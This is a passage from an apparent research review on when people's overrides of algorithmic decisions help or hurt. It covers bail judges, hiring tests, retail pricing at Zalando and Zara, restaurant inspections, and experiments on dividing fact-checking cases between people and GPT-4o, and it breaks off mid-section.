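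The pretrial reports give some clues about how the better and worse judges differed. The worse judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither fact tells you much about risk. They were more willing to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, which do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges about how they decide on money bail, the better ones were 16 percentage points more likely to give high importance to facts such as mental health, drug use and financial resources, and 19 points less likely to give it to demographic facts, mainly race. Both differences are rough estimates because the survey covered so few judges.

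The clearest example of noise is how judges reacted to vivid cases, in which someone had been arrested for murder or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave the judge hearing it almost no information about the next defendants. Yet over the following four shifts, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The effect wore off by the fourth shift.

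If the judges had learned something useful from the event, the defendants they released afterward should have had a lower misconduct rate. The rate fell by only 0.1 points, but the standard error of 2.5 points is too large to rule out a real improvement. The stronger evidence of an overreaction is that the judges' response faded quickly and mainly affected defendants with low risk scores.

### Does the result depend on its assumptions?

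The estimates depend on extending the trend correctly to a release rate of 100%, and a straight line will miss the true figure if the trend bends near the end. A method that allows for a bend puts the misconduct rate for all defendants at 13.5% instead of 14.7%, which would make the judges look worse. The researchers also extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then considered the best and worst cases for the few defendants whom even that judge detained. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. This check is convincing because it requires little guessing, since at least one judge generally released everyone at the lower cut-offs.

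The method also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city requires that, but judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. A judge who worries about violence but not missed hearings could look unskilled because she is pursuing a different goal. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

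A judge might also favour some defendants for reasons the law does not allow. A judge who was more lenient towards young people should still rank young defendants well against one another. But when the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group. Favouritism towards those groups is therefore unlikely to explain the judges' worse results. Judges might still have acted on sympathy for something the researchers did not measure, such as a sick parent at home. Where the law lets judges pursue several goals, as in sentencing, a higher rate of reoffending would not show that they had decided badly.

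Judges may also want to avoid blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, possibly because a judge who has followed the advice is less open to blame if the defendant commits a crime. These effects are large compared with the rest of the literature. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI aids in pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that the tools have had a modest effect or none. If fear of blame causes some overrides, ΔM still measures the harm they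 do, but not all of that harm is due to poor prediction.

Finally, the comparison treats a defendant's behaviour as the same whichever judge releases him, which may not be true. The better judges were 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol. If those conditions prevented misconduct, a judge who used them well would look like a good forecaster. Her discretion would still help, but a court could get the same benefit by letting the algorithm decide whom to release and the judge set the conditions.

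### Exceptions to a job test

Employers face the selective labels problem too, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired at 127 locations for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work (the exact job is confidential). The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and judgement that rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Managers saw the ratings and were encouraged to consider them, but could hire whomever they preferred.

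The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Turnover is expensive for these firms because new workers spend their first weeks in paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days. Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while accounting for differences between locations and trends over time. The test lengthened the average stay by just over 25%. Managers had the final say both before and after the test was adopted, so this result shows that the ratings were useful to them, but not whether they were right to overrule the ratings.

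To study that, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She has passed over two greens to hire the yellow, which makes two exceptions. If she had hired both yellows, she would have passed over three greens for each, making six exceptions, the maximum. Her exception rate is therefore 2 out of 6, or 33%. Dividing by the maximum matters because a manager with few green applicants can't avoid hiring some yellows.

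The average exception rate was 22%. Managers with higher rates had hires who left sooner, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than a firm whose managers were all at the 90th. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 10% at a location one standard deviation above the average.

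Output per hour was no higher under managers who made more exceptions, so the data don't show that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers had a measure of output, such as calls handled or forms entered, for about a quarter of the hires.

### Why comparing managers is weaker evidence

Hoffman and colleagues reason that if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more exceptions would have better hires. Since those managers have worse hires, some exceptions must come from bias or mistakes. But a manager's average also includes the people she hired in line with the test, so it is weaker evidence about her exceptions than it looks.

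Suppose manager A always follows the test, and her hires stay 120 days on average. Half of manager B's hires are green applicants, who stay 100 days, and half are yellow exceptions, who stay 110. B makes more exceptions and has a worse average, 105 days. But if the green applicants she passed over would also have stayed 100 days, her exceptions helped, and forbidding them would lower her average to 100. Her average is lower than A's because of how she chooses among green applicants, or perhaps because she gets weaker ones. The bail study avoids part of this difficulty by comparing each judge with the algorithm on the same mix of defendants, rather than with other judges.

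Some of the exceptions may not be real, because the data include who started work but not who received an offer. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager hired a yellow one, she would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers repeated the analysis for groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held.

The best evidence would compare each exception with the applicant the manager passed over. Hoffman and colleagues could do this in some cases, because managers sometimes hired the passed-over applicant in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than that yellow, which could easily be chance. The evidence is clearer for red exceptions, where passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. So managers who hired a red applicant over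 a better-rated one were usually making a mistake, while hiring a yellow over a green may have done the firm little or no harm.

This comparison has its own selective labels problem, because it includes only passed-over applicants who were still available later and whom the firm then hired. They may be the best of those the managers had rejected, which would make the exceptions look worse than they were, or the best may already have found other jobs, which would make the exceptions look better. The researchers found no sign that applicants who waited longer to be hired were better or worse workers. That is reassuring, but it doesn't cover applicants who were never hired.

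The result may also be particular to this kind of work. The job was one simple task that people did alone. The managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards, so they had less chance to learn which of their hunches were right than someone who hires for her own team.

### Parole officers who override a score

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, reached a more favourable conclusion about overrides. The system it examined scores each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. Parole officers can override the recommendation by choosing a stricter or more lenient level. Powell works for the state department that runs the system.

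The researchers looked at 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores lay close to the line between two levels.

| Officer's decision | Parolees | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose more lenient supervision | 941 | 63% |

These raw rates could reflect differences between the groups. Assamidanov and Powell therefore relied on the random assignment of parolees to officers, some of whom override more readily than others. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones had no significant effect. They infer that officers who chose leniency saved resources without adding to crime. This inference is less certain than the finding about stricter overrides, because failing to find an effect does not show that there was none.

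The data include every parolee's outcome, but only under the level of supervision he received. As with the student advisers, the override also changes what happens to him. Closer supervision may help almost anyone near the cutoff for it. If so, the department could have chosen the extra people at random with the same success. The officers also raised the level more often than they lowered it, so they used more supervision than the algorithm recommended. A fair test would have the algorithm assign the same total amount of supervision as the officers did, just as the bail study has its algorithm release the same number of defendants as the judges did.

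## What overrides did in retail, forecasting and inspections

A retailer can measure what its managers' overrides of stock decisions are worth by following them in some branches, chosen at random, ignoring them in the others, and comparing profits. Several companies have run experiments of this kind. Courts can't, because they would have to jail a random half of the defendants whom a judge wanted to release.

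### New car parts and old ones

An American car parts retailer built a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The tool forecast demand using data such as local car registrations, the weather and each product's history. The company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations and kept those products on the shelves.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) report the company's test of these overrides in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*. For each product, the company followed the tool in a random 15% of the stores concerned and the merchant in the other 85%. The main analysis covers 4,397 products that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores each. The merchants' overrides cut overall profitability by 5.77%. They raised it for growth-stage products, which are new to the market,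 by more than 23% according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall figure is negative because the vast majority of car parts are mature or in decline.

The evidence for the gain on new products is stronger than the evidence for the overall loss. The gain was clear in every published check, while the loss was significant only at the 10% level in most of them, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

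A new part has no sales history, so the tool has little data to use, but the merchants can learn about demand from parts suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer, so suppliers see early demand that an independent retailer can't. The merchants told the researchers that they talk to suppliers about it all the time. In the bakery formula, S (the value of what only the person knows) is large for a new part and small for one with ten years of sales records, though the merchant's noise may be about the same for both.

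*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, an FM Magazine article by Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole, reports a similar pattern in company records, also from a car-parts retailer. The retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store can hold only about 25,000, so a model recommends which parts to stock in each store. In the one product category studied, managers overrode the model in about 48% of decisions. Their changes improved stocking when a product had a short history or volatile demand.

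The article presents this as a case for human judgment, but its figures suggest that most of the overrides were mistakes. Managers overrode the model in about 48% of all decisions, and in 38% they probably shouldn't have. They were right to override it in the other 10% or so, which is roughly one override in five. Under the break-even condition, overrides at that rate help only if the gain from a correct one is nearly four times the loss from a wrong one. The managers were also only slightly selective. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to about 50%.

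Some of the bad overrides had little to do with forecasting. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones. According to the managers, the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both, but only 7% of overrides at company stores reduced the stock, compared with 37% at independent stores. Many of the products the managers left out would probably have sold. This is evidence that managers gave way to the owners, although the owners may have had good reasons to hold less stock than the retailer wanted.

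### Adjusting the forecast and leaving the order to the algorithm

Kesavan and Kushwaha later ran another experiment with Dayton Steele, at a spare-parts chain. This time merchants could change the demand forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, rather than overrule its stocking decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports that this raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the algorithm alone.

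Merchants lost money in the first experiment, where they controlled the decision, and made money in the second, where they only supplied information. This is consistent with laboratory evidence that people do better when they report an adjustment than when they give a complete forecast. But the type of control may not explain the difference, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The first covered only products that a tool recommended removing, so every override it tested was a decision to keep a product. No experiment has yet tested both kinds of control with the same merchants and products.

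In the web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele separate the knowledge in the merchants' adjustments from the noise. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's adjustment. The adjustment changes the variance of the error by

Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η).

Adjusting a forecast always adds some variance, which is offset only if the adjustments tend to run against the algorithm's mistakes. The merchants' adjustments did, adding 2,361 to the variance and removing 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. Correcting a constant bias contributed almost nothing.

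The same figures show that the merchants moved the forecasts slightly too far. If the company had multiplied every adjustment by a fraction c, the reduction would have been 4,130c − 2,361c², which peaks at about 1,806 when c = 0.87. The merchants' full adjustments achieved 98% of that maximum, and halving them would have made the forecasts worse than leaving them alone.

This overall success came from the 521 of 17,476 products that were in the growth stage. Their average squared error was 5.98 with the algorithm alone and 2.35 when merchants could adjust the forecast. For established products, the errors were nearly identical, at 2.26 and 2.25.

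The effect of adjustments on profit also depended on how much money a product made. The researchers ranked products by gross margin, the yearly profit from sales, and split them into ten equal groups. Adjustments raised profits in the top three groups, which supplied 91% of the margin, and lowered them in three of the bottom four. The merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake. Among established products, they changed the forecast about as often for high-margin products (82%) as for low-margin ones (79%), so a company that monitored only how often they intervened would have missed the difference in results.

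Higher profits didn't always come with better forecasts. Adjustments raised profits more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, but the improvement in accuracy was small and statistically insignificant for both groups. The same forecast error costs more on some products than on others, so a company that scores overrides by accuracy may not reward the most profitable ones.

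Most earlier research on forecasting measured only accuracy. Robert Fildes and his co-authors (2009) studied four supply-chain companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them, with large and downward adjustments helping most. People chose which forecasts to change, and there was no random assignment. The spare-parts experiment added a comparison with products whose forecasts nobody could adjust.

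### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, leaves most of its pricing to an algorithm, which sets a discount of 0% to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers can override the algorithm, but only by lowering the price. They follow fashion closely and may notice a change in taste before it appears in the sales data. But their discounts have a weakness, because a manager sets the same one for every country.

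*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company blocked managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of products. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. The company first ranked the discounts by how it predicted the profit margin at the manager's price would compare with the margin at the algorithm's price. In the first experiment, it limited risk by blocking only discounts from the lower-ranked half. That experiment covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the managers did not know about it. In the second, the company blocked discounts of every rank, covering about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days.

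| Discounts blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lower-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The managers' discounts in the first row probably did some harm, but how much is uncertain. The percentage is large partly because it is measured against a small profit. With the discounts in place, one half of these products made a loss that partly cancelled out the other half's profit. In the second experiment, blocking discounts from the same part of the ranking raised profit by only 11%, which could be chance.

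Surprisingly, as the last row shows, profit fell by about a third on products where the company blocked the higher-ranked discounts, so these overrides were worth having. Across all discounts, blocking them reduced profit by an estimated 13%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 29% to a rise of 4%. A company that looked only at the average effect of its managers' overrides would have learned very little, even from an experiment on 650,000 products.

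Even if good overrides drew on information the company's software lacked, the software could predict which overrides would work, partly because its ranking detects mistakes that can be seen without private information, such as a discount that suits Germany but not Italy. Huelden and colleagues suggest another explanation for the good overrides. Zalando limits how far its algorithm can change a price in one week, in case a forecast is badly wrong, but managers can exceed these limits. When the software's prediction also favours a deeper discount, a manager's decision may add enough confidence to justify a change that the limits would otherwise prevent. If this explanation is right, some of the managers' value comes from being able to exceed the limits, and Zalando could gain part of that value without the managers by loosening them.

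Both experiments measured results only while they ran, and two weeks is a short time in fashion retail. A coat that doesn't sell in February may need a much deeper discount in March, so their results may understate the value of discounts that cleared stock early.

### Why Zara's managers kept cutting prices

The Zalando experiments show how overrides affected profit but provide less evidence about managers' reasons for them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines those reasons at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. In 2008, Zara tested a system that recommended weekly price cuts during clearance sales, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then extended the system to other countries but let each country's manager make the final decision. Managers' pay rose with the revenue they brought in, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

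In Zara's winter 2010 sales, which covered 56 countries, country managers followed the algorithm's recommended price 61% of the time where Zara owned the stores and 46% of the time in franchise countries. When they chose a different price, it was more often lower than higher. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, but the median decision was to cut it by 20%.

Managers kept two habits from before the system arrived. They cut the price of anything that looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sales, and they merged groups of products at a single price, which left them fewer prices to set. The chance of an override rose by about 1 percentage point for each extra week that the stock would last at the current rate of sales. An extra price group in a product line raised that chance by 2.6 points in countries with Zara's own stores, but lowered it by 1.5 points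 in franchise countries, where managers seem to have left the more complicated problems to the system.

The system already had data on stock levels and sales rates, so a manager who overrode it because the shelves looked full was using the same data differently. There was a reason for the system's approach, since holding a price can earn more than selling every coat. Managers saw the unsold coats every week, but they had to work out the revenue lost by cutting prices.

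Zara tried to correct this by changing what the managers saw. In 2011, it added a figure for the revenue they had earned so far relative to the full-price value of their stock, which made no measurable difference. In 2012, it showed the same figure beside the manager's own result from the year before, and franchise managers followed the system about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own stores. The increase was largest among those who had followed it least, while those who had followed it most did so slightly less. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean. Still, the results suggest that the figure did little to change managers' habits until they had something to compare it with.

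Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could only compare revenue before and after, and many other things changed at Zara in those three years. Unlike Zalando, they did not test individual overrides. The evidence that Zara's managers were wrong to depart from the system comes mainly from the 2008 pilot, which suggests that the recommendations were good on average, though some overrides may still have been right.

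### Car loans and the quality of the algorithm

At a large American car lender, the head office set list prices for loans and let salespeople at the dealerships negotiate. Robert Phillips, Serdar Simsek and Garrett van Ryzin analyzed the lender's records and estimated that negotiation raised profits by about 10% compared with charging everyone the list price (described in Columbia Business School's *Dealing in Data*, 2014). A salesperson can judge how much a customer wants the loan and what other offers the customer has.

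The researchers then worked out what the lender could have earned with better list prices. Using only the information behind the original list, they calculated a separate price for each market. These prices would have raised profits by up to 27% above what the salespeople achieved. If the original list would have earned $100, the salespeople earned about $110, and the optimised prices might have earned as much as $140 with no negotiation.

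So salespeople who looked valuable compared with the old price list look expendable compared with the new one, even with the same knowledge, because much of their contribution had been to make up for crude prices. The $140 is only an estimate, however, because no customer was ever offered the new prices. It also doesn't show what salespeople could have added to those prices. They might have known things about individual customers that no market-level price could reflect, or they might have bargained the gains away.

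How much overrides help therefore depends partly on the algorithm. Most of the systems in this section are old. Zara's dates from 2008, and the forecasts that Fildes and his co-authors studied are older. A current system would probably make better use of recorded data, leaving less room for overrides like the salespeople's corrections to a crude price list. It would still lack information that nobody had entered, such as what a supplier told a merchant last week. The studies can't show how much of the benefit came from using recorded data better and how much from adding missing information, except where they compare new products with old ones.

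### Boston's restaurant inspectors

Public inspectors face a similar choice, but the outcome of interest is hygiene violations rather than profits. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot with restaurant inspectors in a city that an early version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies as Boston. The figures below come from a preliminary draft of the same title (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), and the published ones may differ slightly.

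In February and March 2016, each inspector ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they meant to visit them. The city added restaurants that two algorithms had ranked highly. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. The city shuffled the restaurants into a single list and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told inspectors that data had helped to choose the additions but did not mention algorithms, so a dislike of algorithms is unlikely to explain what followed.

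The inspectors scored violations by seriousness, from 1 point for a minor defect to 5 for a problem such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points. Those that the algorithms picked averaged almost 12, and the simple-average algorithm did about as well as the machine-learning model. But the inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, and just 27% to 29% of those that only one of the algorithms had.

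A rough estimate of the loss assumes that the restaurants inspectors skipped were like the ones they visited from the same source. Among restaurants with a single source, inspectors would have found 6.8 points per visit if they had visited only their own picks, and about 8.8 if they had visited restaurants from all three sources at the same rate. Their actual choices yielded about 8.0, so they gave up roughly two-fifths of the gain that the mixed list offered. Kim and colleagues write in one place that the better predictions did not improve decisions and in another that they did not fully translate into better decisions. The second wording fits these figures better.

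The inspectors may have had other aims. When asked afterwards, they most often said that the list ignored distance, but one of the algorithms' choices was often closer than the restaurant they visited next. They also did no better at reaching overdue, popular or seriously unhygienic restaurants. They did tend to choose older businesses, open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' choices. They apparently believed that older restaurants, chains and seafood restaurants were more likely to break the rules. If so, they were using a rule of thumb based on facts anyone could look up.

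The pilot has the same selective labels problem as bail and hiring. Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists, and nobody knows how clean the others were. If inspectors skipped the algorithms' suggestions that looked clean, the results would overstate the algorithms' performance and understate the inspectors'. Glaeser and colleagues found that the visited restaurants did not rank noticeably higher in the algorithms' rankings, which is evidence against such skipping but doesn't rule it out. Past violations also partly reflect how strict earlier inspectors were. The 2019 version reports that the algorithms more often picked restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which a city might want to limit even if those picks uncovered more violations.

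The researchers also interviewed inspection departments in other large cities, all of which gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose. One manager said that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more visits around the start of the season, when they are busiest, and that software might not account for this. This is a fair example of private information, though a city could make it unnecessary by giving the algorithm the game schedule.

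### People and AI across 106 experiments

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis on whether people working with AI do better than either alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than either alone in tasks where people outperformed the AI, and in tasks that involved creating content.

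The right benchmark for deciding whether to allow overrides is the better of the person alone and the algorithm alone, since a designer could give the whole job to either. This benchmark is demanding because the researchers learned which was better only from each experiment's results, and where the two were close, luck will have affected which did better. That makes the combination of person and algorithm look slightly worse than it would to a designer who had to choose between them beforehand.

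Even so, the pattern agrees with much of the field evidence. Merchants improved on the algorithm for new parts, where they had knowledge it lacked, but not for old ones. People who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at recognising when its advice is wrong, but a correlation across experiments can't establish that this explains the pattern. In many of the experiments, the AI only gave advice and people had no rule for when to depart from it, so the average is weak evidence about systems that allow overrides only in certain cases.

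The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, according to MIT Sloan, and the AI in them was much weaker than today's. People now outperform AI at fewer tasks, so fewer tasks meet the condition under which combinations did best. Today's combinations don't necessarily do worse than those in the meta-analysis, though, because people may also have become better at using AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) starts from the same meta-analysis and focuses on improving combinations through human learning. To learn when to override, people have to find out which of their overrides worked. Zara's managers saw their total revenue but never what an item would have earned at the price they rejected, which only an experiment like Zalando's can estimate.

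## Dividing cases between the algorithm and people

Zalando's software could predict to some extent which of its managers' discounts would pay off. A company that can make such predictions can use selective automation instead of letting people override every decision or none. The algorithm then decides some cases alone and people have final authority over the rest, so a lot depends on how the designer divides the cases.

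### Sending each case to whoever is likely to do better

The simplest rule is to send a case to a person when they are likely to do better on it than the algorithm. Average accuracy doesn't show which cases these are, because the accuracy of both people and algorithms varies from case to case.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested the rule on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%, so a hospital that compared only averages would give every photograph to the algorithm. Dividing the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm cut the error rate to about 3.5%.

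Part of the gain came from the algorithm's uneven performance. It made no errors on about 40% of the photographs and far more errors than its average on a small group, which the doctors could take over. The rest came from doctors spending the time saved by automation on the remaining photographs. If a clinic has 100 photographs and can pay for 100 readings, automating half of them lets two doctors look at each of the others. Raghu and colleagues therefore compare g(x), the algorithm's expected error on case x, with f(x, k), the expected error when people put k units of effort into it. They assign the algorithm the cases where f(x, k) − g(x) is largest. A clinic that used this division to employ fewer doctors would lose the gain from second opinions.

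An older method, rejection learning, lets a model decline to answer when it is unsure. Let s be 1 for a case the model passes on and 0 for a case it keeps. Developers train the model to minimise the total of

(1 − s) × (the model's error) + s × γ,

where γ is a fixed charge for passing a case on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced γ with the error of the person who receives the case, and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should keep them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then showed how to train the model and the deferral rule together from a sample of the expert's decisions.

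This work usually assumes that a person's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases she receives. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found reason to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using training data in which about 3% of the images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed roughly 10% of all images to a person, those images included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs, so the person saw collapsed lungs much more often than she would in the hospital's usual mix.

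The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants classified smooth galaxies correctly 72% of the time when half the images were smooth, but 62% of the time when 90% were. They apparently expected a more even mix, and after a long run of identical answers they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. The participants were not experts and got no feedback, so the effect may be smaller among professionals who know what kind of cases they receive. People also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models experts whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls with workload, so late in a session the AI may take over a case that it would have left to the expert earlier.

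### Comparing a person with the probability she sees

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to draw the line that allows for how people respond to the AI. (Two of them also worked on the radiology experiment. The figures here come from the August 2026 version of the paper.)

Suppose an AI gives each case a probability x that the right answer is "yes", and x is calibrated, so that 70% of the cases with x = 0.7 are "yes". If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the chance that a person decides correctly when she sees x and can also use whatever else she knows or finds out. The AI should decide the cases where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), and the person should decide the rest.

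In one experiment, people judged whether statements were true. If the AI gives each of 100 statements a 57% chance of being true and calls them all true, it gets 57 right. People who see the 57% and check for themselves get about 64 right, so they should decide these cases. At 81%, the AI alone gets 81 right and people get about 79, so the AI should decide.

The people in the second group would have been right 81 times if they had always agreed with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they must have been wrong more often than right. A person who used the advice perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so selective automation can make decisions more accurate only when people misuse the advice. It may still be worth using because it saves people time.

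The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees, not on its wording or how the AI arrived at it. The researchers can therefore measure V once and use it to predict the results of arrangements they haven't tried. For example, if people don't see a probability for each statement but know that 57% of the statements in their pile are true, their predicted accuracy is V(0.57).

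The assumption can fail when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, she has exactly the same information as the AI. If the AI gives every statement in a pile a 50% probability of being true, she can only guess. If it instead gives half of them 100% and the other half 0%, she knows every answer, even if she sees only the pile's average of 50%. V(0.5) can't be right for both piles. This was a minor problem in the experiment, because when true and false statements were considered separately, the correlation between people's own assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20. It would probably matter more for a radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray.

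### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built from Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access, but they could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and the more accurate they were, the better their chance of winning another $20.

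Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI when its predicted probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse when it was closer to 0 or 1. At 0.5, where the AI's prediction was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The last row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

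| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide between 0.33 and 0.69 and see the AI's probability; AI decides the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| People decide a slightly narrower range without seeing the AI's probability; AI decides the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see only one of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
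| People decide everything without the AI's advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |

The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero. The best arrangement was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation. It was also 2.6 points more accurate than letting people decide everything with advice, and took less than half the human time. In the best arrangement, people decided a little under half of the statements, so its 1.6-point gain over full automation means they were about 3.5 points more accurate than the AI on those statements.

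Participants who could override the AI on every statement did slightly worse than the AI alone, as Snijders described among experts with access to a model. Here, it happened because participants lost more by overriding the AI's confident answers than they gained by improving on its uncertain ones.

When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. People's accuracy varied little within that middle range, so knowing whether the AI's probability was 0.45 or 0.6 hardly helped them. But when people had to decide every case, seeing the probability raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. A court or hospital that must leave every decision to a person would therefore have good reason to show the AI's probability.

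Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accurate a formula would be if it combined each participant's stated probability with the AI's in the best possible way. It would be right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for dividing the cases, so in this task a designer would gain little by collecting people's opinions as an input to the algorithm.

The forecasts of how each arrangement would perform were within 1.6 points of the results. They were furthest off for people working without advice, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for people.

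### Overconfidence and reduced effort

Participants did worse than the AI on the answers it was confident about, mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Participants would have gained an estimated 2.2 points by combining the AI's probability with their own evidence correctly. Correcting only their overconfidence would have gained an estimated 1.7 points, while correcting only the weight they gave the AI's probability would have gained 0.1.

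The professional radiologists made the opposite mistake. They gave the AI's evidence far too little weight but did not overrate their own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overestimate themselves. This is only a guess, because it rests on one group of each, and the two groups did different tasks. Still, it suggests that a company should find out which mistake its own staff make before it pays for training.

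People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was more certain. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave a probability of 50%. This loss of effort did little harm, although some theories of how authority affects effort imply that designers should hide precise predictions to keep people working. The harm was clearest for statements to which the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, where participants' own evidence would have been right 2.7 points less often. Across all statements, the estimated loss was about 0.1 points.

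A designer might try to correct people's mistakes by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by showing 100% whenever the true figure is 75% or more. The researchers calculated that this would raise accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7% if people decided every case and believed the false figures. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration hides useful differences between cases.

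### What changes with a stronger AI

GPT-4o was a leading model in mid-2024. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced it and had internet access. The researchers collected Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements but did not rerun the experiment. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had before.

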